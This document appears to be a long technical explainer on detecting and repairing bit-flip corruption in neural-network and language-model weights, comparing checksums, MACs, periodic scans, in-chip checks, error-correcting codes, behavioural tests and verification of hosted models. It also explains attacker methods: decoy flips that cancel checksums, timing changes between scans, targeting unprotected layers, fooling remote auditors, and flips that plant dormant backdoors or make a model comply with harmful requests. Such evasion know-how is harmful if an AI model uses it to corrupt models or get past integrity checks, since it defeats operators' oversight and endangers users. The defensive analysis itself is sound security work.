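| The top bits of 3 and −5 flip | −125, 123, 12, 7 | 17 |

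The sum exposes a single flip but misses the pair, although the pair does more damage.

Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021), in *RADAR*, built an early run-time check on such sums. To save space, RADAR stores only two bits of each sum $M$:

$$S_A = \lfloor M/256 \rfloor \bmod 2, \qquad S_B = \lfloor M/128 \rfloor \bmod 2.$$

A single top-bit flip changes $M$ by 128, which always changes $S_B$. Two flips in the same direction change $M$ by 256, which changes $S_A$. Two flips in opposite directions cancel out in $M$, so neither $S_A$ nor $S_B$ changes.

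RADAR counters this with a secret key that reverses the signs of some weights before adding them. If the key reverses −5 but not 3, each flip in the table lowers the sum by 128 and the check detects the change. If the key treats the two weights alike, the flips still cancel. An attacker without the key therefore has an even chance of getting one such pair past the check. The drawback is that two flips in the same direction, which a plain sum would always expose, now also cancel half the time.

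The key has only 16 bits, so it has to repeat within a large group unless it seeds a longer sequence. If it repeats, weights 16 places apart always get the same key bit. An attacker who knew which weights were in a group could exploit such a pair.

RADAR makes that harder by interleaving, or building each group from weights that are far apart in the layer. For example, with 128 weights and a spacing of eight, one group contains weights 0, 8, 16 and so on up to 120. The spacing can be secret and differ from layer to layer.

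Li and colleagues tested RADAR against the progressive bit search. Ten chosen flips cut the accuracy of an 8-bit ResNet-18 from 69.79% to 0.18%, and RADAR detected 9.6 of the ten on average. About 9% of the flips the search chose in this model were outside the top bit. A flip in the next bit down moves the sum by 64, which changes the two stored bits only about half the time, so these flips could account for most of the misses.

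When a group of weights fails the check, RADAR sets the whole group to zero. This restored accuracy to 60.69% with groups of 512 weights and 66.33% with groups of 128. The paper's abstract gives a figure of more than 69%, but the highest value in its results table for ten flips is 66.33%.

An attacker who knows about the check can add ten decoy flips to cancel the ten harmful ones in the sum. Detection then fell sharply unless interleaving was used, in which case it stayed near its earlier level. The attacker could also avoid flipping the top bit, though on the smaller ResNet-20 this took about 30 flips instead of ten to do similar damage. Li and colleagues propose storing a third bit of the sum to catch these flips. Even then, a flip in a weight's lowest bit would change the stored bits only about once in 64 times.

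RADAR also checks only the 8-bit weights. It would miss a flip in the 32-bit biases that CoarseHammer attacks.

For ResNet-18, RADAR needs 5.6 kilobytes of stored check bits, little enough to fit in memory on the processor chip. A cyclic redundancy check (CRC), a standard code for catching transmission errors, would need 36.4 kilobytes. In a simulation of an eight-core processor, RADAR made the model 1.83% slower and the CRC made it 9.7% slower. The abstract reports a slowdown of less than 1% for RADAR, but that figure leaves out interleaving, which much of RADAR's security depends on.

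### What a secret tag guarantees

No known pair of bit flips leaves a cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 unchanged. However, anyone can compute the hash, so an attacker who can overwrite both the weights and the reference hash can make them match. A message authentication code (MAC) prevents this by using a secret key to compute a tag. The tag can sit in ordinary memory next to the weights, because nobody can produce a valid tag for altered weights without the key. The calculation should also include each block's position and the model's version. Otherwise an attacker could swap two blocks along with their tags, or restore an older set of weights with its old tags.

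A longer CRC would not be a substitute. Its formula is public, and how flipping a bit changes the CRC depends only on the bit's position, so an attacker can work out a set of flips that leaves the CRC unchanged.

Suppose that a tag has $b$ bits and looks random to anyone without the key. An altered block then matches its old tag with probability

$$2^{-b}.$$

An attacker's chance of success is one in 256 with an 8-bit tag and about one in 4.3 billion with a 32-bit tag. These figures assume a single attempt by an attacker who can't read the key or test guesses beforehand. With $q$ attempts against a $b$-bit tag, the probability is at most about $q \times 2^{-b}$, so 64 attempts against a 32-bit tag have about a one in 67 million chance of success.

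The miss rate of RADAR's two-bit signature depends on which bits the attacker flips. If only one bit in a group of weights flips, RADAR always catches it when it is a weight's top bit and nearly always misses it when it is the lowest. A random two-bit tag would miss a quarter of all changes, whatever they were.

Scanning again with the same key doesn't improve the odds of detection either, because an altered block that happens to match its tag will match on every later scan until the operator changes the key.

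Detecting accidental errors doesn't require a key, because nobody chooses the errors to match a checksum. An ordinary hash is enough for an operator who worries only about ageing memory, as long as the reference hash is correct.

### Scanning the weights once a minute

The simplest run-time check rereads all the weights at intervals and compares them with the reference. A model of 16 gigabytes on an RTX A6000, whose memory has a rated speed of 768 gigabytes per second, takes

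$$\frac{16}{768} \approx 0.021 \text{ seconds}$$

to read. This is about as long as the GPU needs to read the weights for one token. One scan a minute therefore uses only 0.035% of the available reading time. If a bit flips at a random moment, though, it goes unnoticed for 30 seconds on average. A service that generates 50 tokens a second for all its users together would produce 1,500 tokens in that time.

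| Time between scans | Share of reading time | Average delay before detection | Tokens generated meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.0006% | 30 minutes | 90,000 |
| 1 minute | 0.035% | 30 seconds | 1,500 |
| 10 seconds | 0.21% | 5 seconds | 250 |
| 1 second | 2.1% | 0.5 seconds | 25 |

Halving the detection delay requires twice as much scanning. After an alarm, the operator also has to distrust all output since the last clean scan, up to 3,000 tokens with one scan a minute. A company that uses the model to draft emails could probably accept that, but one that uses it to approve payments might have to hold each decision until the next scan comes back clean.

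The table leaves out hashing time, which could be much longer than reading time. At the CPU speeds that Spoczynski and Melara imply for model files, hashing 16 gigabytes takes 6 to 12 seconds. One scan a minute would keep a CPU core busy 10% to 20% of the time, and one scan a second would be impossible on that core. Hashing on the GPU should be much faster.

One of their example commands checks a running model every 30 seconds, but the verification code they print reads the model from a file on disk. A monitor built on that code would not detect weight changes that occurred only in GPU memory.

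Scans can also miss attacks, however fast they run. Li and colleagues point out that run-time attacks can evade periodic checks. An attacker who can write freely to GPU memory and knows the schedule could insert altered weights just after a scan and restore the originals before the next one. Scanning at random times makes this riskier for the attacker. A Rowhammer attacker, who can only flip bits, has less control and would usually have to leave the altered weights in place. A laser attack like the one by Dumont and colleagues leaves no change in memory for a later scan to detect.

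### Checking each weight as the chip reads it

Checking the weights on their way to the arithmetic units closes most of these gaps, because the chip then checks the same copy it calculates with. The difficulty is choosing how much data each tag should cover. A 4-byte tag for every 256 bytes adds 1.6% to the data the chip reads. A 16-byte tag for every 8 kibibytes adds only 0.2%, but the chip then has to hold back 8 kibibytes until the tag arrives, or start calculating with unchecked weights.

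Qi and colleagues avoid most of the separate tags by hiding checks in the weights themselves. Their system, SILK, divides a model with 4-bit weights into units of 512 weights and stores a 36-bit check in the lowest bits of each unit's weights. Because storing the check changes those bits, SILK leaves them out of the unit's own check and includes them in the next unit's.

For each unit $j$, a keyed function computes 36 target bits $c_j$ from the unit's upper bits and from the units before it. The software that prepares the model then adjusts the 512 lowest bits $z_j$ until

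$$H z_j = c_j.$$

$H$ is a secret table of zeros and ones with 36 rows and 512 columns, and the arithmetic keeps only whether each sum is odd or even. Since 36 conditions on 512 bits leave about $2^{476}$ solutions, the software can look for one that barely affects the model. It searches while rounding the weights to four bits, so the weights it rounds later can compensate for the changes.

The choice of which bits hold the check greatly affects the model's quality. On the small language model TinyLlama, using fixed positions raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by 29.5%. Choosing the bits carefully reduced the increase to 0.45%, and adjusting later weights to compensate reduced it to 0.07%. The average increase was below 0.4% for each 4-bit model tested, the largest of which had 14 billion parameters.

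When the model runs, the chip uses a unit in its calculations only after that unit and the next one have passed their checks. An altered weight makes all later target bits unpredictable, so an attacker would have to guess the next 36 bits correctly. The chip locks the key after 64 failed checks, so the chance that altered weights ever enter the calculation is about $65/2^{36}$, or one in a billion. The chip releases results only after a separate 128-bit tag for the whole 8-kibibyte stretch has matched.

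An attacker or a faulty memory chip could trigger the lock by using up the 64 failures, which would put the model out of service. Qi and colleagues don't count errors that memory ECC has already corrected, and they exclude denial of service from their threat model.

Reading all the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B took 0.41% longer with SILK than without any check. With separate tags, it took 1.95% longer for tags on every 256 bytes and 1.19% longer for tags on every 512 bytes. These are favourable cases for SILK. In the worst of ten smaller tests, SILK added 2.4%, compared with about 5% for the separate tags.

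The results come from a chip design that reads four bytes per clock cycle. At 600 megahertz, the clock speed used to estimate the circuit's area and power, it reads 2.4 gigabytes per second, about 1/320 of the A6000's memory bandwidth. SILK could suit a phone or camera, but a data-centre GPU would need many such circuits in parallel. One circuit with its buffers takes up a quarter as much area as the accelerator it protects.

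SILK is also slow when the chip reads a small piece from the middle of the model, because checking has to begin at the start of the stretch. Fetching 512 bytes this way moves 8.7 times as much data and takes 5.3 times as long as with separate tags. SILK would therefore be a poor match for a lookup memory that fetches scattered rows, like the one BadEngram altered.

Nobody has manufactured the chip. Qi and colleagues simulated its logic in detail and found that altered, replayed and relocated data never produced an output. To make forgeries succeed often enough to count, they shortened the checks to between four and eight bits. The results matched their formula, but the figure of one in a billion for 36 bits is a calculation that assumes the keyed function is sound.

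### Repairing the bits with SANAI

SILK can discard a bad result, but the model stays damaged. SANAI, which Rahaman and colleagues used to defend language models against SilentStriker, can restore the original bits. Its language-model version computes 88 parity bits from the top four bits of each of 12 weights (48 bits in all). Together these form a 136-bit codeword in which SANAI can correct any 12 errors, whereas ordinary memory ECC can correct one per block.

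The parity is almost twice as large as the data it protects. SANAI therefore protects only the layers where flipped bits do the most harm, usually about 40% of a language model's weights. It hides the parity in the lowest bits of the other layers, so the model takes up no extra memory.

With these numbers, an attack on sign bits alone can't succeed against a protected layer. Each codeword contains only 12 sign bits, so flipping all of them makes 12 errors, which the code can repair. When Rahaman and colleagues flipped 1,174,405 sign bits in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, its MMLU score dropped from 71.0% to 23.6%. The repair restored every weight and the original score. This guarantee depends on the parity bits being intact, since one wrong parity bit plus 12 flipped sign bits makes 13 errors, more than the code can repair.

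A secret key determines which weights share a codeword. In a test on the image classifier ResNet-18, the researchers used a weaker code that can repair four errors per codeword, and flipped 500 bits chosen by the progressive bit search. When neighbouring weights shared a codeword, 22 codewords had more than four errors and accuracy stayed at 10.1%. When the key scattered the weights, the same flips put no more than three errors in any codeword, and accuracy returned to 94.9%.

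The researchers also tested attacks by someone who knows how the code works. Such an attacker aims for 13 errors in one codeword, which requires flipping more than one bit in at least one weight. The table gives the perplexity of Qwen2-0.5B after attempted repair with SANAI. The undamaged model's perplexity is 17.65.

| Errors the attacker causes | Public layout | Secret layout, attacker has no key | Secret layout, attacker has the key |
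|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 18.1 | 17.65 | 18.4 |
| 65 | 28.0 | 17.65 | 34.9 |
| 130 | 48.1 | 17.65 | 50.4 |
| 260 | 769 | 17.65 | 137 |
| 650 | 37,635 | 17.65 | 1,170 |
| 1,300 | 93,819 | 17.65 | 312,778 |

Without SANAI, 26 well-chosen flips raised perplexity to 11,935. With the public layout, similar damage takes about 600 errors, so the code helps even when the attacker knows everything about it. In these tests, the secret layout completely stopped attackers who didn't have the key.

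Rahaman and colleagues also argue that the secret layout limits the damage from an attacker who has stolen the key, citing the result for 650 errors, but their other results don't support this well. At four of the other five attack sizes, the attacker with the key did more damage than one facing the public layout. On Llama-3.2-1B, this was true at every size they compared.

An attacker can also flip bits that the code does not protect. Ten flips in one layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct cut its MMLU score to 27.0%. SANAI could not repair the damage when it covered 10% or 20% of the weights, because the damaged layer was not among them. Coverage of 30% included that layer and returned the score to 71.0%. The method of choosing layers also matters. Choosing them by the size of their weights left the attacked layer of Qwen2-0.5B unprotected even at 40% coverage. An attacker who knows which layers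 are unprotected can target them, and the code also does not cover the lower four bits of every protected weight.

SANAI handles random errors well, though less well when they also affect the layers that carry the parity. With 12% of the bits in the protected layers wrong and no errors in the parity layers, ResNet-18 still classified small photographs with 93.1% accuracy, compared with 95.1% for the undamaged model. When the parity layers were equally damaged, accuracy was 89.3%.

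As in memory ECC, more errors than the code can repair can lead to a wrong repair. The code that repairs four errors made a wrong repair in about 3% of cases with five errors. A hardware version that repairs two errors made a wrong repair in about 47% of blocks with three. For this reason, the hardware checker raises a flag and leaves the repair to software.

That checker adds only 0.41% to the area of a small accelerator and doesn't slow it down. It stores 14 parity bits in the lowest bits of 16 neighbouring weights and detects any error of one to four bits. The design combines the parity bits with a secret bit sequence to stop an attacker from rewriting them. Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge that about 40 bits of the sequence are enough to predict the rest, and suggest a stronger generator.

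A stronger generator wouldn't be enough, because in this kind of code, flipping a particular data bit always flips the same parity bits, regardless of the other data. An attacker who also flips those parity bits gets a valid block. The secret sequence doesn't prevent this because it is the same before and after the change. A MAC doesn't have this weakness. The checker should still work well against accidents and most Rowhammer attacks, which would have to hit an exact set of at least five bits to go undetected, but it offers little protection against someone who can write anything to memory. The paper presents its keyed repair as fault tolerance with light access control and claims no cryptographic guarantee.

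### Protecting the key and the checker

All the tests of RADAR, SILK and SANAI described here come from the teams that designed the systems, and those teams also chose the attacks. None of the tests used physical bit flips. The systems also differ in what they need to keep safe.

| Check | What must stay secret | What must stay unaltered | What exists so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR | The sign key and the spacing | The stored bits and the checking code | A processor simulation |
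| Periodic hash | Nothing | The reference hash and the checking code | Software for current GPUs, without published speeds |
| Periodic MAC | The key | The checking code | Standard algorithms that an operator can run in software |
| SILK | The key | The checking circuit and its failure counter | A simulated circuit that needs a new chip |
| SANAI repair | The key | The repair software | Software tests with injected errors |
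| SANAI hardware checker | A starting value stored in the chip's fuses | The checking circuit | A simulated circuit that needs a new chip |

In a Merkle tree, the only hash an operator needs to protect is the final one, which is 32 bytes long and is enough to verify all the others. The rest of the tree can stay in ordinary memory, while the final hash could be stored on another machine or in a protected chip. The checking code is harder to isolate because it needs access to the weights.

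Ordinary mistakes in the checking code can be just as serious. In Spoczynski and Melara's PyTorch example, the function marks a model as verified as soon as it has computed a hash. It doesn't compare the hash with anything unless the caller supplies the signers' keys.

An attacker who takes over the host, as in GPUThor, can defeat any check that runs there as ordinary software. A MAC doesn't help if its key is in host or GPU memory, because the attacker could read the key and create valid tags for altered weights. The attacker could also deceive an outside auditor, even one who sends a fresh random number to include in the hash, by keeping a clean copy of the weights, computing the hash from that copy and serving users from the altered one.

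Li and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the attacker can't corrupt the operating system kernel. Spoczynski and Melara treat the host as hostile and trust the GPU, but their defense relies on GPU attestation that current hardware doesn't provide. SANAI's hardware checker would still detect many changes, but it reports them to software, so a compromised host can ignore the warning.

SILK offers the most protection here because its key and checking circuit are on the chip, which withholds results computed from altered weights. Its designers assume that nobody attacks the chip physically and that the software that prepared the model was trustworthy. Even if both assumptions hold, an attacker who controls the host can change a prompt before it reaches the chip, or an answer after it leaves, without altering the weights.

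## Detecting corruption from the model's behaviour, and repairing it

A check on stored weights can't detect a fault in the chip's arithmetic or in the compiled instructions. Customers of a hosted model can't run such a check, since the weights are on someone else's machine. Checking what the model computes can help in both cases, but it misses a changed weight that has too little effect on the result being checked.

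### Test inputs with known outputs

The simplest behavioural check runs the model on a fixed input, such as one of the reference images that Kučerák and colleagues suggest, and compares the output with a stored one. Comparing raw scores can reveal changes that comparing answers would miss. In the traffic-sign example, the backdoor flip raised the "90 km/h" score for an ordinary picture from 3.08 to 3.15 but left the answer at "stop". Comparing scores to two decimals would detect this flip even if the defender did not know the trigger.

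Comparing a model's outputs on test inputs with stored outputs can reveal an altered weight only if the weight affects the model's output on at least one of those inputs. Many neurons output exactly zero for some inputs, which hides any change in the weights that multiply their output. If a neuron is active for half of all pictures, the chance that none of ten independently chosen test pictures activates it is about 1 in 1,000. Language models also have weights that most prompts don't use, such as the embedding-table rows for rare words.

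Raw scores can also differ for harmless reasons. A GPU rounds after each addition, so the result can depend on the order of additions, which can change with the number of requests the GPU is handling. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, cite an experiment in which a large Qwen model, given the same prompt 1,000 times with random sampling off, produced 80 different outputs. An operator can use software that fixes the order of additions, or tolerate small differences and miss corruption that changes the scores only slightly.

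*LM-Fix* (2025) applies the idea to language models. According to Karamat and colleagues, it sends one fixed test vector through the model, compares the last layer's numbers with a stored reference, and uses up to 5% more memory. Its tests included PrisonBreak, an attack whose bit flips make a model comply with harmful requests. Karamat and colleagues note that it misses bit flips with little impact, and that an attacker who knows the test vector could target weights the vector doesn't exercise.

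Even a one-token test reads about as much memory as a full scan, which checks every bit. Test inputs are therefore most useful for faults a scan can't detect, such as broken arithmetic or wrong settings.

### Bait for the attacker's search

NeuroPots, a defence from 2023, plants "honey neurons" to attract attackers who choose bits by their gradients. Suppose a neuron outputs 2 and the next layer multiplies this by a weight of 0.3. If the defender multiplies the output by ten and divides the weight by ten, the product is still 0.6, but the weight's gradient is ten times as large. The attacker's search then ranks that weight higher, and the defender monitors that weight for changes.

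*DeepNcode* (2024) notes that checking a few honey weights takes much less work than checking the whole network. The defender still needs a checksum or protected memory to detect changes to these weights and restore their original values. *Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions* (2025) reports that models trained to tolerate altered weights need 60–80% fewer honey neurons for the same protection.

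*Crossfire* (2025) points out that NeuroPots doesn't detect changes outside its honey neurons and can't certify that a repaired model is back in its original state. If 1% of the weights are honey weights, a random flip has a 1% chance of hitting one. Honey weights also have no effect on CoarseHammer, which doesn't use gradients. NeuroPots suited the attacks of 2019 and 2020, which relied on gradient searches, but is a weak defence against later ones.

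### Row sums for a matrix product

A neural network spends most of its time multiplying matrices, or tables of numbers. Here the first matrix contains inputs and the second contains weights:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}.$$

The rows of the weight matrix add up to 11 and 15. The first row of inputs is 1 and 2, so the first row of the result should add up to 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41. Its entries are 19 and 22, which do add up to 41. If the chip wrongly computes 26 instead of 22, the sum is 45, and the difference of 4 reveals the error.

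*V-ABFT* (2026) explains how a second sum locates the error. This sum weights each number by its column position. The predicted sum for the first row is 63, but the faulty row gives 19 + 2 × 26 = 71. Dividing the difference of 8 by the error of 4 gives 2, so the error is in column 2. Subtracting 4 from that entry repairs it.

The check behaves differently if a weight is wrong. Flipping the top bit of an INT8 weight of 6 turns it into −122.

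| What happens | Sums of the weight rows | Predicted sum of the first result row | Actual sum | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11 and 15 | 41 | 41 | Pass |
| The chip computes 26 instead of 22 | 11 and 15 | 41 | 45 | Error found |
| The weight flips before the chip adds up the rows | −117 and 15 | −87 | −87 | Pass |
| The weight flips after the chip adds up the rows | 11 and 15 | 41 | −87 | Error found |

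In the third case the chip multiplies the wrong matrix correctly, so the prediction and the result agree. *Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers* (2025) describes the usual method, which derives the prediction from the two matrices being multiplied. An operator who instead computes the sums from the approved weights and stores them safely can also detect later flips. Two opposite changes in the same row of weights would still cancel out in the sum.

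Storing the sums also saves computation, because when a model generates one token for one user, adding up the weight rows again would take about as many additions as the matrix product itself.

Integer arithmetic is exact, so any difference between the sums means an error. One method described in *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) keeps only the remainder after division by 239. Flipping one bit changes an integer by a power of two, which is never a multiple of 239, so a single flip in a result always changes the remainder.

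Comparing floating-point sums requires a threshold because of rounding. In BF16, an output between 1 and 2 can have a rounding error of up to 0.004. Over a row of 4,096 such outputs, the errors typically add up to about 0.14. A threshold of 0.6 would rarely cause a false alarm, but it would miss an error of 0.5 in a single output. *V-ABFT* therefore adapts its threshold to the data.

For two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, the check adds less than 0.1% to the number of operations. Actual overheads can be much higher, presumably because the chip also has to move the extra data. *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026) reports an average overhead of 8.89% for one GPU version. It also notes that single bit flips are a minority of the faults that start in a GPU's logic gates, so a method that corrects one wrong number per row may not repair a real fault.

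### BARE-AI and the statistics of each layer

Rahaman and colleagues designed BARE-AI to detect unusual behaviour instead of checking each calculation. Counters in the chip record statistics of each layer's activations, such as the average, the spread and the share close to zero. A small classifier, trained on runs of clean and damaged models, classifies the pattern as normal or abnormal. The alarm threshold is the clean average plus two standard deviations. If the clean values follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of them exceed it.

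| Flips in the weights | Detection accuracy | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent bits | 95–98% | 2–3% |
| Sign bit | 90–93% | 5% |
| Fraction bits | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| One random bit | 91.3% | 4.2% |
| Eight random bits | 97.4% | 2.9% |

These figures are somewhat inconsistent. In a 32-bit weight, 23 bits belong to the fraction, so the first three rows imply an accuracy of about 79% for one random flip, not 91.3%. Even the 70–75% for fraction bits is surprisingly high, since flipping the lowest fraction bit changes the weight by only about one part in ten million.

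False alarms would also be a problem. With a 4.2% chance of a false alarm per check, a chip that checks once a minute would raise about 60 a day. Real flips are rare, so nearly every alarm would be false. The operator could respond to an alarm with an exact scan of the weights, which takes little time, but shouldn't shut down a service because of an alarm alone.

Against attacks designed to keep the statistics normal, detection accuracy was still at least 93.8%. For language models it ranged from 74% to 95%. All of these results come from a large classifier running in software, which a much smaller circuit would replace on the chip. That circuit and its counters add less than 4% to the chip's area, about 2.5% to its energy use and about 10% to the model's running time. Rahaman and colleagues don't report how accurately the circuit detects flips. The most informative measurements include the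 model's loss, which normally can't be calculated without the correct answers, and those aren't available when the model is serving users.

BARE-AI's overhead doesn't rise with the number of flipped bits, whereas an error-correcting code needs more check bits to repair more errors. But the monitor can't tell a damaged model from a healthy one receiving unusual inputs unless its training covered such inputs. Rahaman and colleagues leave tests with changing inputs to future work.

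A dormant backdoor would be hard for this monitor to detect. In the traffic-sign example, the flip changes the scores for an ordinary picture much less than scores normally vary between pictures. A triggered picture might set off the alarm because the neuron's output is unusually large, but the same picture would then set it off even if nobody had changed a weight.

### Checking a model on someone else's computer

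A customer who receives only text can check it by replaying the request on a trusted copy of the model. This is difficult because language models usually choose their words partly at random. The server adds random noise to the score of each possible next token and picks the token with the highest total. In Karvonen and colleagues' method, the provider and the verifier use the same seed, a number that determines the noise, so the verifier can reproduce almost every choice.

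Suppose the trusted copy's totals are 8.4 for "Paris", 8.3 for "London" and 5.0 for "banana". If the provider returned "Paris", the gap is zero. A gap of 0.1 for "London" could be due to rounding, but a gap of 3.4 for "banana" is suspicious. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with a threshold set from honest runs.

More than 98% of tokens matched exactly in honest runs. The method distinguished a model rounded to 4-bit weights from the original with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen altered sample higher than an honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The evaluation allowed 1% false alarms. Detecting a subtler change, storing the KV cache in an 8-bit format, took roughly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

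The basic method requires no extra work from the provider except sharing the seed. The verifier processes the finished text in one pass, which is often three to five times as fast as generating it. If the provider also sends a compressed record of the model's activations, two tokens are enough to detect the 4-bit version.

Outsiders can use the method only for models with public weights, but the provider of a closed model can use it to check its own servers. A customer who can't get the random seed can request answers with the randomness switched off, but a dishonest provider could run the correct model only for those requests.

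An earlier method, TOPLOC, compares the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer with those from a replay of the same computation. Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) argue in *TensorCommitments* that an attacker can change earlier layers while barely altering those values. When a provider replaced some of the weights with an approximation that was cheaper to run, TOPLOC caught 73% of cases and the paper's own method caught 92%.

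TensorCommitments lets a verifier check the provider's computation without rerunning the model. The provider first sends a short cryptographic value that commits it to the internal results of every layer. The verifier then selects some layers and asks for particular numbers from them. The provider must prove that these numbers match the commitment, and the verifier recomputes them from the known weights. For a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters, this added 0.97% to the provider's time, and the verifier's work took 0.12% as long as running the model.

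The audit can easily miss a single changed weight. Baser and colleagues show that the chance of catching a fault in one layer is at least

$$p\left(1-(1-\rho)^k\right),$$

apart from a negligible chance of forgery. Here $p$ is the chance of auditing that layer, $\rho$ is the share of its numbers that are wrong by more than the allowed tolerance, and $k$ is the number of values checked. If a flip spoils one of 5,000 outputs, the verifier audits half the layers and checks 100 values in each, the chance is about 1%. It would take about 69 such audits to have an even chance of finding the flip. A flip near the start of a layer spreads to more outputs and is easier to catch, but one that changes a result by less than the tolerance always passes.

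A full cryptographic proof would avoid the sampling problem. According to Karvonen and colleagues, such a proof takes 803 seconds for one pass through a model of the same size, after 986 seconds of preparation.

### Few flips and dormant backdoors

Some of these methods have faced a handful of flipped bits, but the experiments described here don't include a dormant backdoor.

| Method | Most relevant test | Would it notice a dormant backdoor? |
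|---|---|---|
| LM-Fix | Random and targeted flips in language models | Possibly, if the test vector uses the altered weight |
| BARE-AI | One to eight random flips, and 4 to 12 flips spread over several layers | Unlikely on ordinary inputs |
| DiFR | Rounded weights, wrong sampling settings and simulated bugs | Only if the verifier replays a triggered request |
| TensorCommitments | Noise added across a layer's weights | Only if the audit hits an altered result outside the tolerance |

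The result for 4-bit rounding is little guide to how well replay detects bit flips, because rounding changes nearly every weight slightly and so affects every answer. Replay should detect a flip that makes the model produce gibberish even more easily than it detects rounding, but it should find almost no gaps when a flip leaves ordinary answers unchanged, however many ordinary tokens the verifier checks.

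Replay has an advantage over a fixed test set, though, because it uses real requests, some of which may contain the trigger. If the verifier replays 1% of answers, it has a 50% chance of catching at least one triggered answer in its sample after the attacker has used the trigger 69 times. The verifier would have to score each answer separately, because an average over thousands of ordinary answers could hide a single bad one.

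### Finding the damaged layer

After a check signals corruption, BitFlipScope, from Karamat and colleagues, can locate the damage even without a clean copy of the model. A language model consists of many blocks, each adding its output to a running result. BitFlipScope slightly strengthens and weakens each block's contribution and measures how the model's loss changes. Strengthening the faulty block raises the loss sharply and weakening it lowers the loss, while changing a healthy block has much less effect.

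The method adds up these changes for each block and flags any block whose total is far above the median. In tests that flipped one critical bit, it found the damaged block in all four cases on an 8-bit Llama 3.2 3B and all four on Llama 3.1 8B. It also found pairs of damaged blocks and flagged none in an undamaged model. The flips in these tests cut accuracy to below 4%. A dormant backdoor hardly changes the loss on ordinary questions, so this method would probably not locate it.

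When a clean copy of the model is available, BitFlipScope runs it and the possibly corrupted model on the same inputs and looks for the first block where their internal results diverge. It then hashes the tensors in the suspect layer and compares individual weights only in tensors whose hashes differ. For a model with 16 blocks, this takes about 17 million comparisons instead of 1.9 billion. But the method requires running the clean model, and an operator who has it running on another server could send users there instead.

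### Reloading is usually better than repair

When there is no clean copy of the model, BitFlipScope switches off the faulty block. BARE-AI resets any weight in a suspect layer that is too far from the layer's normal average. Both methods can make a ruined model usable again, but neither recovers the original weights.

| Repair method and model | Accuracy before | After the flips | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
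| BARE-AI, ResNet-50, 20 flips | 75.3% | 5.2% | 72.5% |
| BARE-AI, Llama-3.2-1B, 100 flips | 67.3% | 22.0% | 27.0% |
| BitFlipScope, Llama 3.2 3B, one flip | 61.0% | 3.2% | 51.0% |
| BitFlipScope, Llama 3.1 8B, one flip | 69.0% | 3.9% | 56.0% |

BARE-AI's repair results are also inconsistent. For a ResNet-18 that an attack reduced to 29.3% accuracy, one table lists 94.1% accuracy after repair and another lists 46.9%. The lower figure is from an attack that flips the signs of large weights, which this repair method is likely to handle badly. If a layer's weights average about zero, flipping a weight's sign barely changes its distance from the average. The filter therefore can't distinguish a flipped large weight from a healthy large weight and may reset both.

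Replacing the damaged tensor from a clean copy restored full accuracy in every case that Karamat and colleagues tested. They argue that storage and network speeds can make reloading a whole model slow, and that the saved copy may itself be corrupted. The risk of a corrupted copy is another reason for operators to verify the file's signature before loading it.

Reloading a small model is also faster than searching it for the fault. An 8-bit model with three billion weights takes up about 3 gigabytes, so a drive that reads 3 gigabytes per second can load it in about one second. Hashing adds one or two seconds at the CPU speeds discussed earlier. BitFlipScope's full search without a clean copy runs 256 questions through the model 256 times, which takes about 11 minutes at 100 tokens per question and 10,000 tokens per second. Karamat and colleagues found that using either 64 questions or 64 runs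 gave the same result, and using both shortcuts would cut the time to about 40 seconds.

A one-terabyte model would take five or six minutes to load from the same drive, so replacing a single tensor could save time if the operator already knew which one was damaged. The operator would still have to verify the other weights to rule out a second fault. Approximate repair makes most sense for a remote device that has no clean copy and can't download one quickly.

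Reloading the weights doesn't remove the cause of the corruption. A defective chip will make more errors, and a Rowhammer attacker can flip the same weak cells again. The operator should move the model to other hardware and keep untrusted programs off that machine. Saving the damaged weights before reloading lets an investigator see which bits changed and whether the changes look random or chosen.

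### What to do with answers already given

Reloading the weights doesn't correct anything the model has already produced. The operator should also empty the KV cache, because it may contain keys and values that the damaged model computed, and the restored model could go on using them.

The operator then has to work out when the damage began. With exact scans, it must have begun after the last clean scan, but behavioural checks give less certainty. If a check misses 30% of faults, the chance that it missed an existing fault $n$ times in a row is $0.3^n$, so the operator has to go back six checks to bring that chance below 0.1%. This assumes that the misses are independent, but a check that repeats the same test input may miss the same corrupted weight every time.

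An operator who has kept the prompts, answers and seeds can use the method of Karvonen and colleagues to replay the suspect period on a clean copy of the model. At a few dollars per million tokens, checking 100 million tokens would cost a few hundred dollars. A large gap between the record and the replay indicates an answer that the clean model probably wouldn't have given, including one caused by a backdoor trigger. The operator can then correct the affected records and inform the users, starting with decisions that are hard to reverse, such as payments or medical advice.

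Without those records, the operator can't tell which answers were affected and has to treat all of them from that period as suspect. Keeping prompts for later checks creates a privacy risk, so an operator that handles sensitive data may prefer to scan the weights more often and keep logs for a shorter time.
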